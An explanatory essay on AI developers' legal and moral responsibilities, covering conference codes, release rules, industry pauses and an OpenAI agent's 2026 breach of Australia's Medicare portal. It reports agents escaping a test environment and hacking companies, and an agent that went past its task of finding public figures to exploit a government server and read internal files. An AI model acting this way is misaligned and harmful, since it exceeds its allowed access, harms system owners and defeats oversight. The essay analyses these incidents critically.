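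The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has an ethics code for submitted papers that covers both how researchers did the work, such as whether they treated human participants properly, and its likely effects on society. The conference makes allowance for foundational research, but it separately asks authors who release an easily misused model what safeguards they have arranged. It therefore treats releasing a model as a further act that needs its own justification, even if the paper needs none.

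The ACM code covers far more activities, but the association can do little to a member who ignores it beyond ending their membership. NeurIPS can reject a paper, which matters a great deal to a young researcher, but it has no such power over a company that trains a model without submitting a paper about it.

### A university releases a model

Suppose a group at a private university trains a language model to study how such models learn to reason. The model turns out to be very good at finding security flaws in software. The group publishes a paper about it, then posts the weights on a public website for free.

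| Rule | Training the model | Publishing the paper | Releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European patent law | A new technical method may be patentable | The findings are not patentable, and publishing first usually prevents a later patent on the method | No further effect |
| EU AI Act | Outside the Act if the purpose is purely scientific | Outside the Act | May bring the model under the Act |
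| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing is on the market yet | Information, so not a product | Perhaps software, but probably exempt if the release is not commercial |
| State laws, at or below 10²⁶ operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| State laws, above 10²⁶ operations | The university becomes a frontier developer, unless New York exempts it | It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk | It must publish a report on the model |
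| ACM code | Avoid harm and assess risks | The same | The same |
| NeurIPS rules | Treat participants and data properly | Discuss harms to which there is a direct path | Describe the safeguards |

The state laws would probably never apply, because few universities have enough computing power. If the group had 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would need 10²⁶/(4 × 10¹⁷) seconds, or about eight years, to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even with 10,000 chips, it would need more than nine months. Most university groups adapt models that other people have trained, and the California and New York definitions count only the computing power that the developer itself uses.

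If a university did reach the threshold, its duties would depend on its location, ownership and income, which have little to do with the model. New York's law covers models developed elsewhere that operate in the state, but it exempts only institutions located there, so a university in Massachusetts could have duties that one in New York City did not. The Illinois law applies to "persons", and its list of them ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so it might cover the private University of Chicago but not the public University of Illinois. A university might also count as a large frontier developer if its fees, grants and hospital income totaled more than $500 million. From 2028, Illinois would require such a university to hire an independent auditor every year.

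It is hard to say whether the release ends the AI Act's research exclusion. The group made the model purely for science, and scientists often share such models so that others can check their results. But anyone can now use it for any purpose, so it is difficult to say that it is in service solely for research. However, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge, and a university could argue that its release was not commercial. That argument would be much weaker if a company had paid for the project in order to use the model.

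The Product Liability Directive is clearer, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds the software into a product, the company can be liable for its defects. This could be a sensible way to share costs, since the company earns money from the product and can buy insurance. It doesn't show that the university was right to release the model, because misuse of a free model harms victims as much as misuse of a paid one.

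The group could avoid most of these questions by giving the weights only to researchers who wanted to evaluate the model. It would then not be deploying the model under any of the state laws, and it could more easily claim a purely scientific purpose in Europe. Limiting access would also be more responsible morally, because the group could refuse to give the weights to anyone suspicious.

These rules work less well if training a model is itself dangerous, because most of them impose their main duties at or after release. American policy on dangerous biology applies to the research itself, because a virus can escape from a laboratory before anyone decides to release it. Similarly, if a model broke into people's computers during a test, a rule that took effect at release would come too late to protect them.

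### What the legal lines can show

Legislators tend to prefer tests that officials can check. An official can usually find out whether a company has released a model and estimate how much computing power it used, but can't easily find out why researchers trained the model. California's law makes this preference explicit. It requires a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, whether outsiders can verify that it applies, and whether simpler definitions are possible.

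These are good reasons for choosing a rule, but they don't make the rule a measure of danger or blame. A company that used slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations may have built a more dangerous model than a less efficient rival that used twice as many. The California legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

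Research exemptions have survived, which is evidence that institutions can separate research from release well enough to administer a law. It is much weaker evidence that they can separate research from development when both happen in the same building, as the uncertainty over internal use in Europe shows. Being able to make either distinction wouldn't settle whether the people inside an exemption have acted well. A legislature may exempt universities because their work is usually harmless, because they can't afford the paperwork, or because they lobbied effectively, and only the first reason has much to do with the ethics of research.

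The New York law states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. Its preamble adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. So a developer who has filed every document on time may still have failed to take due care.

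## What responsibility do the builders of powerful AI carry?

New York's phrase "due care" leaves open who owes the care and how far it extends. Some people think builders are responsible for any harm they could have foreseen. Others think a careful developer is right to take part, because a careless one would otherwise lead development. Still others place most of the responsibility on governments and the people who deploy and use AI.

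### Answering for foreseeable harm

Pope Leo XIV argued that builders bear responsibility for what they make in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) in which he called technology "never neutral". His predecessor Francis had argued in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that technological products are not neutral because they shape how people live and what they can do, often to suit powerful groups. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI, added that these products also reflect the outlook of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. It called for people to be accountable at every stage of a decision made with AI. On this view, a hospital is responsible for trusting a diagnostic program, and the program's developer is responsible for errors that better testing would have found.

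Builders have duties because developing technology is an intentional act with foreseeable effects. An atheist who thinks Pitt was right about bridges can accept that. The duties don't depend on the claim that artefacts are "never neutral", which is too strong, since a kitchen knife embodies no moral value.

A developer of general-purpose AI has more uses to foresee than the developer of a specialized tool, though she may object that she designs for no particular use and so foresees none. If a model can write any kind of software, she knows that some customers will ask it for malicious software, even if she doesn't know which ones. She has a better excuse for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, provided she looked for possible harms.

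On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies accepted some of this responsibility in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

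The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if doing so "ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a slowdown or promise to stop anything themselves, and a person can ask a government for such tools while continuing to speed up development. In their defence, one engineer's resignation might change little, whereas a tool for checking that every company had slowed down could change a lot. People who build something only because others would build it ought to want a rule that binds everyone, and these employees asked for the tools that such a rule would need. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but backing a particular rule that cost them money would be better evidence of their sincerity.

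Employees also have a duty to warn, similar to the one Wolpert gave scientists, but an employer can obstruct it. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A company that silences its researchers can't shift responsibility for warning the public onto them.

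### The careful developer

In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic defends its own role in developing powerful AI by arguing that, if the technology is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less about safety. OpenAI gave a related reason in its 2018 charter, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effect on society.

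OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anyone who takes part only to keep careless rivals from leading should make such a promise, because they have no reason to race a careful rival. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard with each other, though both describe themselves as safety-conscious. Each may doubt that the other is careful enough, in which case their mutual distrust is driving some of the race.

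The claim that a replacement would be worse could justify the work, not merely excuse it. But in the replaceability calculation, a tiny difference in recklessness, which nobody can measure, is enough to change the result.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told The New York Times in 2023, after leaving Google, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He used to quote Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems when asked about dangerous research, but had stopped. The excuse is probably true of some of his work, since several people independently found versions of backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that he helped popularise in 1986. But Hinton didn't say that the others would have been more reckless, and by calling it an excuse he seemed to admit that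 it didn't justify his work.

A developer that claims to be careful also needs to say when it would stop. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could defend the change with its original argument, that a careful company that stops while a careless one catches up lets the careless one take the lead. But the new policy lets the company continue in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If three companies are within weeks of one another and all adopt this policy, none has a significant lead, so none would pause.

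Anthropic did keep to another limit. It refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" for refusing. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, as a believer in replaceability would predict. However, nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist as well. They were trying to ensure that no company took the work, just as the fifty applicants for the chemical weapons post could have left it unfilled only if they all refused.

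Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has shifted his emphasis from the inevitability of powerful AI to its pace. In January 2026 he called its arrival a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei can consistently think that powerful AI is inevitable and that its timing is not. But if companies can affect the timing, they are partly responsible for it.

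### Was restraint futile?

The pauses of 2026 offer some evidence on whether companies can slow down. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

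If calling restraint futile means that no company can afford to stop, these pauses are only weak evidence against it, because most were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large run, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. Companies can evidently stop for weeks when their own agents have embarrassed them, but nobody has shown that one could stop for a year.

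Or they may mean that stopping does no good because rivals carry on. Whether that is true depends on the harm. If the danger is that powerful AI will exist at all, a rival's model may be as dangerous as one's own. If the danger is that a company's agents will break into other people's computers during training, a pause prevents those break-ins, even if a careless rival causes others. The replaceability argument therefore does not excuse a builder for harm from accidents in her own laboratory, which is the kind of harm the August pauses were meant to prevent.

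A longer pause would require cooperation. Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Whether the companies are in one depends on how they rank the outcomes. This table uses invented numbers, with higher numbers better for the company making the choice.

| The company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
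|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone means winning | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is dangerous for the winner too | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone means winning, a company does better to race whatever its rival does, and only an enforced rule could hold the companies back. If racing alone is also dangerous, a company does better to pause if its rival also pauses. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so the company should pause when q is above one half. It mainly needs reliable information about its rival, and evaluators inside the rival's offices could provide some.

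Altman said in September that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, and he pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. His statement is consistent with believing that racing alone was dangerous, but it is also easy to make. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The pauses weaken the claim that restraint is futile against accidents, but they hardly test whether it would work in a long race.

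### Deployers, users and governments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful argument for looking beyond the builders of AI when assigning responsibility. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to be reorganised around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, which would give the people who deploy it time to decide what it may do and to keep control of it.

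Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences to be further downstream, such as in email filters. They also want governments to make society more resilient rather than concentrate on keeping powerful models out of circulation.

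This argument is good for emails but weaker for agents, because an agent that probes a website for flaws is itself acting suspiciously, and a developer who is watching can see the target and the method. In any case, Narayanan and Kapoor gave developers and deployers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation to fill the gaps. Their expectation that AI will spread slowly also offers little reassurance about harm that happens before a company deploys anything.

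Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can also shift responsibility away from the original builder because other people can change the model after its release. Willison quotes a 2026 letter that defended open models by appealing to a long tradition of "learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer because many people could scrutinise them, and that if AI was widely available, large institutions could check the power of smaller bad actors. Anthropic did not sign the 2026 letter. In its own statement, it warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied ever having advocated a ban.

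Releasing a model's weights brings real benefits in scrutiny and competition, and someone who strips the safeguards from a free model to commit fraud is fully to blame for the fraud. But a developer who chooses to release the weights gives up the power to refuse a customer or withdraw the product, so she should check the model more thoroughly beforehand than a company that can correct its mistakes. Whether large institutions can defend themselves in time is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a bank and a small hospital.

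Governments can share this responsibility, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence places almost all of its duties on the builders. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it would be odd to cite it as a case of government taking responsibility. Its defenders can still say that companies understand their own systems better than officials do, and that an agreement is much quicker than a law.

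### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When companies, customers and officials all contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three habits that let people avoid answering for harms they could have prevented: treating software faults as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

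The Therac-25 overdoses show how failures can combine, but investigators could trace them to human decisions. In a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a deeper problem. He started from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. The maker of an ordinary machine meets these conditions for its design, and the operator meets them for its use. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so the maker can't predict them and the operator can't correct them in time. Matthias concluded that for some harms nobody meets the conditions, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

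One reply to Matthias is that a developer who can't control an agent's thousandth step still controls whether it runs, what it can reach and who is watching it. If she runs it knowing that she can't predict what it will do, she has chosen to take a risk. We judge the owner of a loose dog in the same way. This reply works when the harm is of a foreseeable kind, but it gives no grounds for finding anyone at fault when the developer took every sensible precaution.

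For those cases it helps to separate what people want when they ask who is responsible, as Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci did in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People may want someone to blame, someone who can explain what happened, a public body that can demand the explanation, or someone who will work to prevent a repetition. Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, a company may still be able to explain it, pay for it and fix the cause. Under the European rules on defective products, for example, victims can receive compensation without any finding of fault.

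The involvement of many people is also less of a problem than it looks, because each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. Each soldier in a firing squad is guilty of the whole killing. An organisation can also decide some questions of accountability in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to appoint "a named executive" who is accountable for the risks from their use of AI. The executive isn't guilty of everything that goes wrong, but can't claim that those risks were another department's job.

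### The agent on the Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics through an online portal run by the government agency Services Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent was supposed to find publicly available figures.

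Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Early on 19 June it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything.

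OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

| Delay | Length | Who could have shortened it |
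|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents as they ran |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI, by telling the agency what it knew so far |
| From the email to the central government | 9 days | Services Australia, and OpenAI by contacting senior officials directly |

In late September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI "will face legal consequences" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). By early December, it had faced none in the criminal courts. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically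 broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the main offence of unauthorised access in Australia's federal criminal code requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did either.

This looks like Matthias's gap, but only for criminal guilt. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, flew in to explain the incident to a parliamentary committee in October, so somebody could answer for it. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. OpenAI may also have been morally at fault in the ordinary sense. A company that puts safeguards on its public models expects them to misbehave without those safeguards. It could therefore foresee that an agent with fewer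 safeguards and internet access might do something it shouldn't, even if nobody could have predicted which portal would be involved.

The incident is awkward for anyone who argues that a careful developer should build powerful AI because a less careful one otherwise would. OpenAI can fairly say that it searched its records, reported what it found and told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and that a worse company might never have looked. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light otherwise. But we learn little about whether OpenAI took enough care in June by comparing it with an imaginary worse company. And if OpenAI had not run that agent, a rival would not have sent one to the same portal to ask about skin medicines.

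The breach also fits poorly with the view that users and deployers carry most of the responsibility, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and set its task, and no customer misused it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule about accidents would place responsibility first on OpenAI. The Australian government did leave a hole in its server, and Kwon indirectly criticised it when he said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". That hole doesn't excuse OpenAI, but the government may still have let down the people who relied on it to protect what was on the server.

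### Who owed what

A researcher who gives an AI agent a task has to consider how the agent might complete it. A question about medicine spending sounds harmless, as did putting viral DNA into a bacterium to learn about genes. But if the published figures don't answer the question, a persistent agent may look for unpublished ones. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand when the agent should give up, and penalize it in training for going further. She should also report anything strange in her results. She doesn't control when her company notifies a foreign government, and if she clearly reports a breach but that government isn't told, most of the blame lies with others.

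Engineers build the environment the agent runs in. They could limit the sites it can reach, block requests that look like attacks, and send an alert when the agent makes one. The week before Kwon's hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Such a search is therefore possible, and it would have helped the Australians far more while the agent was still running. An engineer who asks for these controls and doesn't get them has a partial excuse, but it weakens if she keeps launching agents without them.

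Executives decide how much computing power goes to safety, how fast the next model must be ready, and who may stop a run. At OpenAI, Kwon said, the share of computing power for making models behave as intended had risen to "a low double-digit percentage". Executives also decide when to tell the victims of a breach. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, which would justify a delay of a few days. But after 29 days, one agency still did not know about a hole in its server that it could have closed if OpenAI had sent a one-line warning. Even when no individual engineer made a serious mistake, the executives are responsible for an arrangement in which many small omissions could add up to a breach.

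The state had several conflicting duties. It owned the portal, so it had to keep it secure. An official advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework warns that frontier AI turns known weaknesses and old systems into a "vulnerability storm", and tells agencies to get basic security measures right. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found Services Australia only "partly effective" at managing cyber security incidents, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, and the agency agreed to the ten recommendations it received. As the victim, the government was also in the best position to report the crime formally, but the police said they had never received a formal report.

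The Australian government had been relying on existing laws, which its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) describes as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies were free to decide whether to disclose a breach like the one by an OpenAI agent. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it did not publish the findings. It plans a regulator with the power to impose large penalties. Punto Informatico's *Obblighi e sanzioni per le aziende AI in Australia* lists six duties for AI companies, including maintaining safety controls throughout development and deployment, allowing independent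 evaluation, and reporting incidents promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Ministers intend to put the legislation to parliament in 2027.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee who meant to break into anything, so the offence would close much of the gap in criminal guilt. It could still be unfair if courts used hindsight to judge which steps were reasonable, and a company might respond by producing paperwork instead of improving its controls. A fine on the company also would not establish which of its people had failed in their duties, so an executive who refused to pay for monitoring could leave shareholders to bear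 the penalty.
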